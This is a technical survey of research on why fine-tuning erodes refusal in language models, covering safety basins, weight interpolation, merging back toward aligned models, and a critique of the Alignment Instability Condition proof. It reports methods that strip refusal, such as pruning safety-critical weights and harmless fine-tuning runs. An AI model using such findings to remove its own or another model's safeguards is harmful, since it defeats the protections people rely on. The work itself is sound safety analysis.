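Fine-tuning does not move weights at random. When Peng and colleagues plotted the path of a training run along random directions, it hardly showed, because a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular line. They give the typical cosine between two random directions as √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of weights, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. They instead plotted the path on the line from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, and saw refusal fail along it.

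The edge of the basin found by changing the weights in random directions is different from the edge that training crossed. If "the basin" means the region where the model still refuses, then the claim that refusal stays intact while fine-tuning stays inside the basin is true by definition. It becomes a prediction only if someone can measure the basin in advance, without knowing which direction training will take.

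Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, compared the effects of moving a model's weights in random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions. For random directions, they added independent noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. Models performed almost equally well within a region around the original weights, but lost their abilities outside it. In their account, pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities, and later training creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities such as maths, coding and safety. This would explain how a model can lose refusal and still write fluently, since its weights can leave the safety basin while staying inside the larger one. Basin sizes vary between models, and Mistral had a narrower safety basin.

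The worst-case direction is the one in which a step of a given length does the most damage. Performance collapsed almost immediately along this direction, even in models with wide basins in random directions. Chen and colleagues found that training on harmful data moves a model in nearly the same direction. They argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as the model stays within the basin.

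They also examined the directions in which three fine-tuning runs moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The run that broke refusal moved the weights a total distance of only 0.071, while the model could tolerate random noise with a length of 250.99, about 3,500 times as large.

For seven billion weights and σ = 0.003, the length of the noise is about σ√n = 0.003 × 83,666 = 251. This length combines seven billion small, unrelated changes, so the noise typically moves the model by only σ, or 0.003, along any single direction chosen in advance. Training can put its whole movement into one direction, so a run of length 0.071 can move the model about 24 times as far as the noise does along the direction that matters.

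Suppose refusal depends on just one direction in weight space. The model refuses with probability σ(3 − 100x), where σ is the logistic function and x is the distance moved along that direction. It initially refuses 95.3% of the time. Random noise of total length 251 typically changes x by 0.003, which keeps the refusal rate between about 94% and 96%. A move of length 0.071 along the direction reduces it to 1.6%. This model has a very wide basin by Peng and colleagues' test, even though a tiny change in the right direction removes nearly all its refusals.

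Training on harmless data can also break refusal at distances where random noise does not. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 25 updates, and it then answered most harmful requests. Even if every update had moved every weight by 0.0001, a large step for full fine-tuning, and no weight had ever reversed direction, the total distance would be about 209. That is less than the length of the noise that Chen and colleagues found harmless in the same model family. A developer therefore can't protect refusal just by keeping the weights within the distance at which noise is safe, even when the data are harmless.

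### Model size and length of training

Chen and colleagues found that basins widen as models get larger and as training goes on. Llama 2's 13B chat model also has a wider basin than the 7B one, though this is only one pair of models.

The evidence on length of training is mixed. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise worsened *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They saw a related effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, where the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after fine-tuning to follow instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

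These results conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. A model trained for longer starts with better perplexity, so it can lose more and still end up ahead, as often happened in the experiments with small amounts of noise. Chen and colleagues measured whether a model still succeeds at a task, which is a coarser measure. The experiments with noise and OLMo measured text prediction and general benchmarks, not refusal, so they don't show whether longer pretraining makes refusals more durable.

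### Whether other abilities have basins

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was specific to safety. When they changed the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat along one random direction, its scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually, with no steep edge. They describe capability as peaking at the original weights and declining from there, but the abstract algebra score had another peak at α = 0.2, and the US foreign policy score was slightly better at α = 0.15 than at zero. A test of one model along one direction on three subjects is weak evidence for a general difference between safety and capability.

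Chen and colleagues, who also found basins for other abilities, attribute the disagreement to how the models were scored. Scores that count success or failure show plateaus, while likelihoods change smoothly. Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token, as the models did in Peng and colleagues' tests, and has only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If noise lowers the probability of the refusal token from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still refuses and its refusal score stays the same, although the token's log-probability has fallen from −0.11 to −0.51. When the probability drops below 0.5, the output switches and the request counts as a failure, so a steady decline in probability appears in the score as a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

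A score averaged over 80 requests will have a steep edge only if most of the requests switch at about the same distance. That is plausible for refusals, because Llama 2 almost always opens them with one of two phrases, so a change that weakens those openings would affect nearly all requests together. Multiple-choice questions have little in common, and a model prefers one option strongly on some and only slightly on others. They would therefore switch at different distances, and the average would decline gradually even though each question is scored as right or wrong. Both research groups could then be describing the same kind of change in the underlying probabilities.

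A flat refusal score should not reassure a developer too much, because the model may already have lost most of its margin, and a test that always takes the most probable token cannot detect this. The loss affects users because deployed chatbots often choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the example above, a chatbot that chooses tokens this way would begin with a refusal only 60% of the time, even though the test still shows perfect refusal.

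Other experiments suggest that average capability can stay stable near the original weights while performance improves on some tasks and worsens on others. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 random changes to Qwen2.5 models, with σ = 0.005, and tested each changed model on seven tasks in maths, coding, story writing and chemistry. Many changes improved one task and worsened others. Improvements and specialization were both more common in larger models.

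But these improvements may be weaker evidence about weight space than they appear. Gan and Isola's method selects the best of many randomly changed models on a small test set and combines their answers by vote. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged, added fixed random numbers to the model's output scores, and then selected and voted in the same way. This matched and sometimes exceeded the gains, so variety in the outputs may be enough to produce them. There may still be useful structure around the weights, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) provides some evidence for it. Across 72 combinations of model and behavior, those with wider regions in weight space also tended to have more random changes that improved the behavior (correlation 0.43).

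### What a wide basin guarantees

Training changes a model's weights in directions that differ from random ones, but Chen and colleagues proved that tolerance of random noise still gives some protection against a change in any direction, including the worst. The proof applies to a *noise-averaged* model, which is the average behavior of many copies of the model, each with different random noise in its weights.

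Let p be the share of noisy copies that refuse a given request. Fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, which shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap, so if nearly all the old copies refused, some of the new ones must too. The proof gives the smallest share of new copies that could refuse, given only p, d and the noise level σ.

The worst case is the one an adversary would choose if they could decide at which points in weight space the model refuses, provided those points made up a share p of the old cloud. To make the refusing share of the new cloud as small as possible, the adversary would choose the points where the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old cloud's is lowest. For two normal distributions of the same width, that ratio depends only on t, the position along the line of the move, and it is lowest at the end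 the model is moving away from. In the worst case, then, the model refuses at every point up to some cutoff c and complies at every point beyond it.

The rest involves only one dimension. In the old cloud, t has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so the share of copies below the cutoff is Φ(c/σ), where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Setting this equal to p gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the new cloud, t has a mean of d, and the share below the same cutoff is Φ((c − d)/σ). Substituting for c gives the guarantee:

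refusal rate after the move ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

If p = 0.9, σ = 0.003 and fine-tuning moves the weights by d = 0.003, then d/σ = 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed refusal rate is Φ(1.28 − 1) = Φ(0.28), or about 0.61. It falls below one half when d exceeds 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038, and is about 0.24 at d = 0.006.

These distances are tiny compared with the length of the noise, which is about 251 in a model with seven billion weights. The noise is long because there are so many weights, but the guarantee depends only on how far the noise extends along a single direction. A model with a hundred times as many weights would tolerate noise ten times as long at the same σ, but its guarantee would be no better.

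The guarantee is therefore nearly useless for real fine-tuning. The run that broke refusal in Qwen2.5-7B moved the weights by 0.071, more than 18 times the distance at which the guarantee falls below one half. At 0.071, the guaranteed refusal rate is zero to more than a hundred decimal places. Chen and colleagues use larger values of σ, up to 0.03, elsewhere in their paper. If a model still refused 90% of the time with that much noise, the guarantee would fall below one half at about 0.038, about half the distance the run covered.

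Refusal may survive fine-tuning even when the guarantee is empty. The formula describes the worst possible arrangement of refusals around the model, so a particular fine-tuning run may move the weights much farther than the guaranteed distance and do no harm. However, a developer cannot use the formula to know this beforehand.

The guarantee covers an average over noisy copies of the model, but a company normally deploys a single set of weights, which can behave differently. In principle, the deployed model could comply with a request that 90% of its noisy copies refuse. To benefit from the guarantee, the company would have to add fresh noise to the weights for every request and accept any loss of quality. It would also have to estimate p by testing many noisy copies.

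### Training a model to have a wider basin

Since a larger tolerable σ improves the guarantee, Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin through training. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss of the noisy copies:

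average of L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ½σ² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

When the noise is small, the approximation shows that training with noise favors weights around which the loss is flat on average. This doesn't necessarily lower the *sharpness*, the curvature in the single worst direction. In a model with billions of directions, one very sharp direction may add so little to the sum of curvatures that training barely flattens it, even though it could be the direction in which fine-tuning breaks refusal.

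Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 127 million weights and compared it with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. The experiment supports the claim that noise during training can widen the basin of a small model, but it is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning. The Alpaca results for AdamW and noise training are nearly identical.

They also did not measure refusal. A stronger test would be to apply noise while safety-training a model with several billion weights, fine-tune it on 100 Alpaca examples as Guo and colleagues did, and count how many harmful requests it still refuses.

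## Interpolating between the original and the fine-tuned weights

Noise moves a model in directions that training rarely takes. The straight line from a starting model to its fine-tuned version is more relevant, because it runs in the direction of the total change that training made. If θ₀ is the list of original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned list, the models on the line have weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, for α between 0 and 1

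Making an interpolated model takes no training, only a weighted average of each weight in the original model and the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned one. Researchers interpolate between models to test whether they lie in the same basin, and developers do it to *merge* models, hoping to keep the strengths of both.

### The loss barrier

The loss may rise between two good models, and the height of that rise is the loss barrier. For two models with about the same loss L, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define it as

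barrier = highest L(θ(α)) on the line − ½[L(θ₀) + L(θ₁)]

Suppose the two ends have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between them have losses of 0.55, 0.90 and 0.60. The highest loss is 0.90 and the average loss at the ends is 0.42, so the barrier is 0.48. If the loss had never risen above 0.44, the barrier would be 0.02, and the two models would count as linearly mode connected.

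The formula is misleading when the loss differs between the two ends, as it does when fine-tuning has removed refusal. If the loss on refusals climbs steadily from 0.1 to 2.1, the formula gives a barrier of 1.0 although there is no hump. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) instead subtracts the weighted average (1 − α)L(θ₀) + αL(θ₁) at each point, which gives zero here. Zero means only that the loss never rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends, so refusal may still have been lost.

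### Why a shared checkpoint usually removes the barrier

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) returns the absolute value of x when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. It does the same when w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, because the neurons have only swapped places. Averaging the two sets of weights gives w₁ = w₂ = 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input.

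This problem is severe for separately trained networks, since nothing makes the same neuron play the same role in both. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other can help. Kiss and colleagues did this with pairs of image classifiers, but large barriers remained unless the networks were much wider than usual. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, have symmetries beyond neuron order that also need aligning.

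Models that share part of their training usually don't need this treatment. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists shared early training and aligned neurons as the two settings in which linear connectivity commonly appears. The evidence for the first comes from an experiment by Frankle and colleagues (2020), as described in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They trained one network for a short time, copied it, and trained the copies separately on the same task, and the finished copies were linearly connected. According to Juneja and colleagues, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found the same for models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, while models trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they began with identical random weights. So the shared starting model must already have learned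 something.

Zhou and colleagues found that when they averaged the weights of two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, the new model's activations were close to the average of the two models' activations. If this also holds for the final output scores, it would explain why the loss has no hump between the two models. The usual training loss is a convex function of those scores, so the loss for averaged scores is never more than the average of the two losses. The researchers associate this averaging behavior with a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the models, so long or aggressive fine-tuning could plausibly break it.

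### Language models that end up in different basins

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested connectivity in Google's language model T5-base. They trained pairs of copies that differed in one setting, then measured performance at 24 points between the two copies' weights. The tasks were MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test.

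With full fine-tuning, the copies remained well connected when the data order differed, when random noise had been added to the starting weights, and after 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 steps. With adapters, a different data order caused only a negligible dip in performance along the path between two copies, but a different random initialization caused a large drop.

Qin and colleagues suggest that training more parameters improves connectivity. Shared pretraining seems at least as likely an explanation. The fully fine-tuned copies shared all of T5's pretraining, while the adapters began as random new layers, so two adapters with different initializations shared no training. Their neurons could then have ended up in different orders, as in the example of the absolute value.

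Their other results support this reading. Adapters with the same initialization stayed connected even when each copy trained on a different half of MNLI. Qin and colleagues could also join the differently initialized adapters with a low-loss curve, but they had to train the curve on the task to find it, so this is a weaker kind of connection than a straight line.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the loss barrier between pairs of LoRA-tuned language models rose with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even in heavily overfitted models. If the loss is the usual average over tokens, a barrier of 0.35 would lower the typical probability of a correct token by about 30%. According to the paper, LoRA's low rank keeps the models in one basin. But Qin and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models also stayed connected after long training, so low rank may not be necessary.

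Juneja and colleagues found clear exceptions among fully fine-tuned models. They compared many copies of BERT that were trained on MNLI and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. The copies performed similarly on ordinary MNLI questions but differed greatly on HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge" because the words are the same.

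The five models with the best scores on the word-overlap part of HANS were well connected to each other, and so were the five with the worst. The loss on ordinary MNLI questions rose when interpolating between a model from one group and a model from the other. The models fell into two basins, one for those that used sentence structure and one for those that treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A model's basin predicted its HANS score much better than its sharpness did. Similar clusters appeared in a paraphrase task, where longer training made models near the center of a cluster more firmly part of it.

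These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Qin and colleagues, who averaged over three runs per setting and did not select models with opposite strategies. BERT also needed a randomly initialized classification layer. Either difference could explain why only one group saw barriers.

This result matters for safety because fine-tuning runs with nearly the same task score can produce models that use different strategies, and a barrier in the ordinary task loss can reveal the difference. Juneja and colleagues did not measure refusal, so it remains open whether such a barrier would also separate models that lose refusal from models that keep it.

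### Barriers and internal mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues deliberately trained networks to classify images using different strategies. They added a small box to pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, and made the box's position depend on the correct label. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely on the box, while one trained on the original pictures had to recognize the object. Moving the box at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's.

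Lubana and colleagues call two models *mechanistically similar* if the same changes to the input leave the performance of both unaffected. The box network and the object network were not mechanistically similar. A curved low-loss path joined them, but no straight one did, even after reordering the neurons. From this and a theoretical analysis, they conclude that two models must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order.

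Two models may use different mechanisms even if the task loss stays low along a path between their weights. Lubana and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model connected to the pretrained one in this way, and may therefore fail to remove its reliance on a shortcut. If the mechanism for refusing survives harmless fine-tuning, the same reasoning would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that ten examples restore refusal. But low task loss along the path can't establish that the mechanism survives, because the task may not use it.

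### A flat path for one measure can be steep for another

Suppose a model's loss on maths problems is the same everywhere on the line between the original and fine-tuned weights. For one harmful request, the refusal token scores 3 points above the compliance token at the original weights and 1 point below it at the fine-tuned weights. If scores change linearly with the weights, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest they roughly do, the refusal token's lead is 3 − 4α at a fraction α of the way along the line. A model that always picks the top token then refuses until α = 0.75 and complies after that, with no change in its maths loss.

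Qin and colleagues saw this kind of divergence between two real tasks. As the weights moved from a model trained on MNLI to one trained on ANLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, performance on MNLI fell almost steadily while performance on ANLI rose. The model kept forgetting its first task along the way, even though no point on the line had worse performance on both tasks than the ends did.

A behavior can also switch abruptly while accuracy changes smoothly. Yang, Si and colleagues (*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, 2026) merged two versions of Qwen3-4B: "Instruct", which answers directly, and "Thinking", which reasons at length first. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 78.4% for Instruct to 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% for mixes with 30%, 50% and 70% of the Thinking weights, and was 88.2% for Thinking itself. The share of answers in thinking mode was 0% for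 the 30% mix, 64% for the 50% mix and 100% for the 70% mix. Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on how its answer begins, so refusal could plausibly switch in the same way.

Yang and colleagues infer that the two versions are linearly connected because the cosine similarity of their weights is above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence, since two lists of weights with equal lengths and a cosine of 0.99 are still separated by 14% of that length. The run that broke refusal in Qwen2.5-7B moved the weights by only 0.071 in total, which would leave the cosine almost exactly 1.

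### Averaging CLIP with its fine-tuned version

Interpolation's best-known success is in keeping models robust to distribution shift. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, was trained on pictures and captions from the web and can classify new pictures by matching them to written labels. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, makes it more accurate on similar photographs but often less accurate on other kinds of picture. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, a method they call WiSE-FT, largely avoids this trade-off.

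Their main experiment fine-tuned every layer of a large CLIP model. The last column gives the accuracy of the model halfway along the line.

| Test pictures | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned | Average of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
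| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an older model) | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned model on all six tests. On the five shifted sets, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average, while averaging the original and fine-tuned weights raised it to 3.5 points above the original model. Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy on the shifted pictures along the same line between the two sets of weights, so their results provide evidence that a connection in task accuracy alone does not.

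They attribute the gain partly to the two models making different mistakes. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' output scores. The original model was generally more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the more accurate model in each case tended to determine the combined prediction. They describe a similar pattern when all layers are fine-tuned, but do not establish its cause.

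The damage would not have shown up in ordinary test accuracy. When a smaller CLIP model was fine-tuned at two different learning rates, its ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but its accuracy on images from shifted distributions differed by as much as 8 points. This closely parallels Kwak and colleagues' finding that training settings affect refusal.

The method has two limits that matter for safety. First, Wortsman and colleagues tested it on natural changes in the pictures, not adversarial ones. Second, combining two image classifiers can correct mistakes that each makes alone, but an aligned model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, so merging it with its fine-tuned version can realistically restore the original level of refusal but not improve on it.

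### Merging back towards an aligned model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, applied the same idea to refusal. They fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on four harmless tasks, then merged each result with its starting model. They tried nine values of λ, the share of the fine-tuned weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose the one with the best task performance on held-out data, without considering safety. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, averaged over three seeds, was 1.2% before fine-tuning.

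| Task | ASR, fine-tuned | ASR, merged | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Medical answers | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Writing code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Using software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.899 | 0.927 |

Merging reversed 92% of the rise in ASR caused by training on the medical task and 54% of the rise caused by training on reasoning, without lowering the score on either task. The benefit was less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where merging lowered the ASR from 17.9% to 12.3% after training on reasoning but raised it from 8.1% to 9.4% after training on tools. Fine-tuning on tools had not made the model less safe.

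Refusal must return somewhere on the line because the line ends at the original, aligned model, so its return alone is not evidence for a safety basin. The more interesting result is that refusal returned while the task gains remained. On the medical task, most of the useful change must have come before most of the damage as the weights moved from the original model toward the fine-tuned one. This fits the basin picture, in which a model can move some way before refusal fails, but it also fits the simple example in which each request has its own margin.

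Farn and colleagues' comparison of merging methods shows that the task score is a poor guide to whether a mixture is safe. Linear merging gave a medical score of 0.574 and an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.1%. SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, gave 0.579 and 24.3%. The arc and the line should nearly coincide for two models this close together, so the most likely reason for the gap in ASR is that the two merges used different values of λ. If so, the change in λ raised the ASR by 20 points while hardly affecting the task score. Merging also doesn't have to use one λ for the whole network. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the layers that deviate from safe behavior.

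Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, moved in the other direction, from aligned models back towards their pretrained versions. At every tenth of the way, they measured accuracy, calibration and performance on ToxiGen, a test of hateful language where a higher score is safer. Here are some of the results for Google's Gemma-3-12B, with accuracy and expected calibration error measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

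| Share of aligned weights | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | ToxiGen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Accuracy varied little and peaked between the pretrained and aligned models, while calibration error rose almost linearly. Moving the weights a tenth of the way from the aligned model back to the pretrained one lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points but instruction following by less than one, so measuring only accuracy and instruction following would have missed the loss. Qwen2.5-7B lost an even larger share of its advantage in the same step, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, below the pretrained model's 60.3.

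This drop looks unlike the flat region that Peng and colleagues found on the line between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2. But they measured refusal, and a model may refuse harmful requests while doing badly on ToxiGen. The ToxiGen score may also be crude, since it was exactly 43.2 for the pretrained Gemma and for three of the mixtures. The result is compatible with the safety basin, but it suggests that safety properties other than refusal can lack a flat region of the same width.

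Hu and colleagues explain the recovery of calibration through linear mode connectivity, which they assume from earlier work. Their own figures don't quite support their further argument that any merged model is at least as safe as the pretrained one, which anyone can already download. Several Qwen mixtures had slightly lower ToxiGen scores than the pretrained model, and mixtures of both models scored higher on a test of hazardous knowledge than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned version. The differences are only a few points, but a merged model can score outside the range of the two models it combines, so a developer needs to test its safety directly.

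## Curvature and the search for a safety subspace

Interpolation can locate the point where refusal fails on the way to a fine-tuned model, but it doesn't explain why training on maths problems moves the weights towards such a point when they could move in many other directions in a space of billions of dimensions. Researchers have therefore looked for a *safety subspace*, a small set of directions in weight space (together with all their combinations) that controls refusal. If one exists, developers could try to keep fine-tuning out of it. Springer and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that refusal depends on a few directions and that training curves into them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no subspace that affects safety alone.

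### A small set of sensitive weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided evidence for this idea in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored the weights of Llama 2's chat models separately for their contribution to refusals and to ordinary answers, then looked for weights that mattered only for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights made it comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

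Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores, whatever else those weights did, instead cut accuracy to about 35%. Guessing would score about 37% on these six tests, so the model had lost practically all of the ability they measure. The weights that matter most for refusing are also essential for ordinary language.

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to 1% of the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate rose from 15.3% to 59.1% when they chose the weights by their estimated effect on safety, but only to 15.6% when they chose them at random. So refusal is far more sensitive to some weights than to others, which is consistent with the wide basins that Peng and colleagues found in random directions.

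Protecting those weights does not necessarily protect refusal. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 Alpaca examples, after which attacks on the model succeeded 94% of the time. They then repeated the training with some weights frozen, starting with those most important for refusal. The attack success rate was still 94% with nearly half of all weights frozen, and 89% with two thirds frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

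### Why an unrelated update should miss

Suppose that refusal depends on d of the n directions in weight space, and that fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. Since all directions are equally likely, each of the n directions receives on average 1/n of the step's squared length, and the d directions together receive d/n. With d = 700 and n = 7 billion, that is one ten-millionth. A step of length 1 would then move the weights by only about 0.0003 within the d directions that affect refusal.

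Springer and colleagues prove a version of this argument and use it as a *null model*, a prediction of what would happen if fine-tuning had no structure. For a random step of length η, the expected loss of refusal is about

½η² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / n

which is tiny if only a few directions are curved. Since harmless training often does remove refusals, real updates can't be random in this way. The simplest explanation is that they overlap with the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues concentrate on a subtler possibility, in which the overlap is almost zero at first and training creates it.

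### How training could curve into the sensitive directions

They call their explanation the *Alignment Instability Condition*. Let g now stand for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and H for the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. F is the Fisher information for refusal, and P is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the d directions where F has the greatest curvature. The condition has three parts:

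- *Low-rank sensitivity.* Each of the d directions has a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to almost nothing.
- *Initial orthogonality.* The length ‖Pg‖ is close to zero, so the first steps of training hardly touch the sensitive directions.
- *Curvature coupling.* The length ‖F^½ P H g‖ is at least γ, a number above zero. Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it, and F^½ multiplies each direction by the square root of its curvature. A positive γ means that the training path bends towards directions that matter for refusal.

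To see how far the path bends, treat training as a smooth flow in which the weights move with velocity −g. The gradient itself changes along the way, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg. After a short time t,

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½t² Hg

Within the sensitive directions, the first term nearly vanishes because of initial orthogonality, and the remaining movement grows as t². The loss of refusal is half the square of the movement, weighted by curvature, so

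loss ≈ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 2⁴ = 16. (The main statement of the result has an extra factor of λ, but γ already includes the curvature, and the proof in the appendix leaves λ out.)

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −x + xy, and the model's score for refusing is 3 + 10y. At first, the loss has no slope in y, so training only raises x. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces the loss, and y falls at a growing rate. It has fallen by about 0.005 at time 0.1 and about 0.020 at time 0.2. Doubling the training time therefore quadruples the change in y and multiplies the KL divergence on the harmful request by about sixteen.

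### The gap in the proof

The proof does not establish growth as t⁴. It relies on the quadratic formula for KL divergence, whose error can be as large as the cube of the total distance moved. Most of that distance lies outside the sensitive directions and grows in proportion to t. Even if the initial overlap is exactly zero, the argument guarantees only that

loss ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³ (to leading order)

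for some constant C. The expansion of the path holds only for short times, and at short times t³ is larger than t⁴. At t = 0.01, it is a hundred times larger. The right-hand side is negative until t exceeds 8C/γ², and a KL divergence can never be negative, so up to that point the guarantee is empty. By then, the expansion may no longer hold.

The appendix does not close the gap, because its proof of the t⁴ result subtracts a term of order t³ and still concludes that the loss grows as t⁴. The same t³ error appears in a second version, in which the sensitive directions rotate during training, and in a third with weaker assumptions. The rotation also subtracts a term of order t² from the movement. Springer and colleagues describe its effect as a minor correction, but the term is of the same order as the coupling and could cancel it.

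All three parts of the condition can hold while refusal hardly changes. Suppose the refusal score in the two-weight model is 3 + 10(y + x²/2). The new term has zero slope at the starting point, so the Fisher information, the initial gradient and the coupling are the same as before. During training, y falls by about t²/2 while x²/2 rises by nearly the same amount. At time 0.2, the score has moved by 0.002, compared with 0.2 without the new term, and the KL divergence grows as t⁸.

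Such exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network, but the example shows that the condition doesn't guarantee the loss, which the paper calls "structurally inevitable". A weaker claim does hold. If the first step of training has no effect on refusals, their log-probabilities change at most in proportion to t², and the KL divergence usually grows as t⁴. The size of the divergence then depends on γ and on how the refusal score itself curves.

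None of the paper's experiments tracks refusal during training, so the fourth power is also untested. The experiments don't measure γ either. Springer and colleagues consider the second derivatives too computationally demanding, but checking the condition requires only the product Hg, which a researcher could estimate from the change in the gradient after one very small step.

A fourth-power curve starts slowly and then climbs steeply, but in Qi, Panda and colleagues' training runs on Llama 2, most of the rise in attack success rate came in the first 10 updates. This doesn't rule out a fourth-power curve, because the acceleration could have happened within those 10 updates, and attack success rate is not the quantity in the theorem. A better test would be to save the model after every update and measure the KL divergence on harmful requests. Growth as t² would point to overlap from the start,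 while growth as t⁴ would point to a path that bends.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues first checked for low-rank sensitivity. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled for safety, and compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell off sharply in every layer.

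Part of this drop would occur with any data, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 therefore had to be zero. The decline among the first 100 is informative, but interpreting it requires a comparison with another skill. Guo and colleagues compared refusals with science questions and found that curvature was concentrated for both, though less for science questions.

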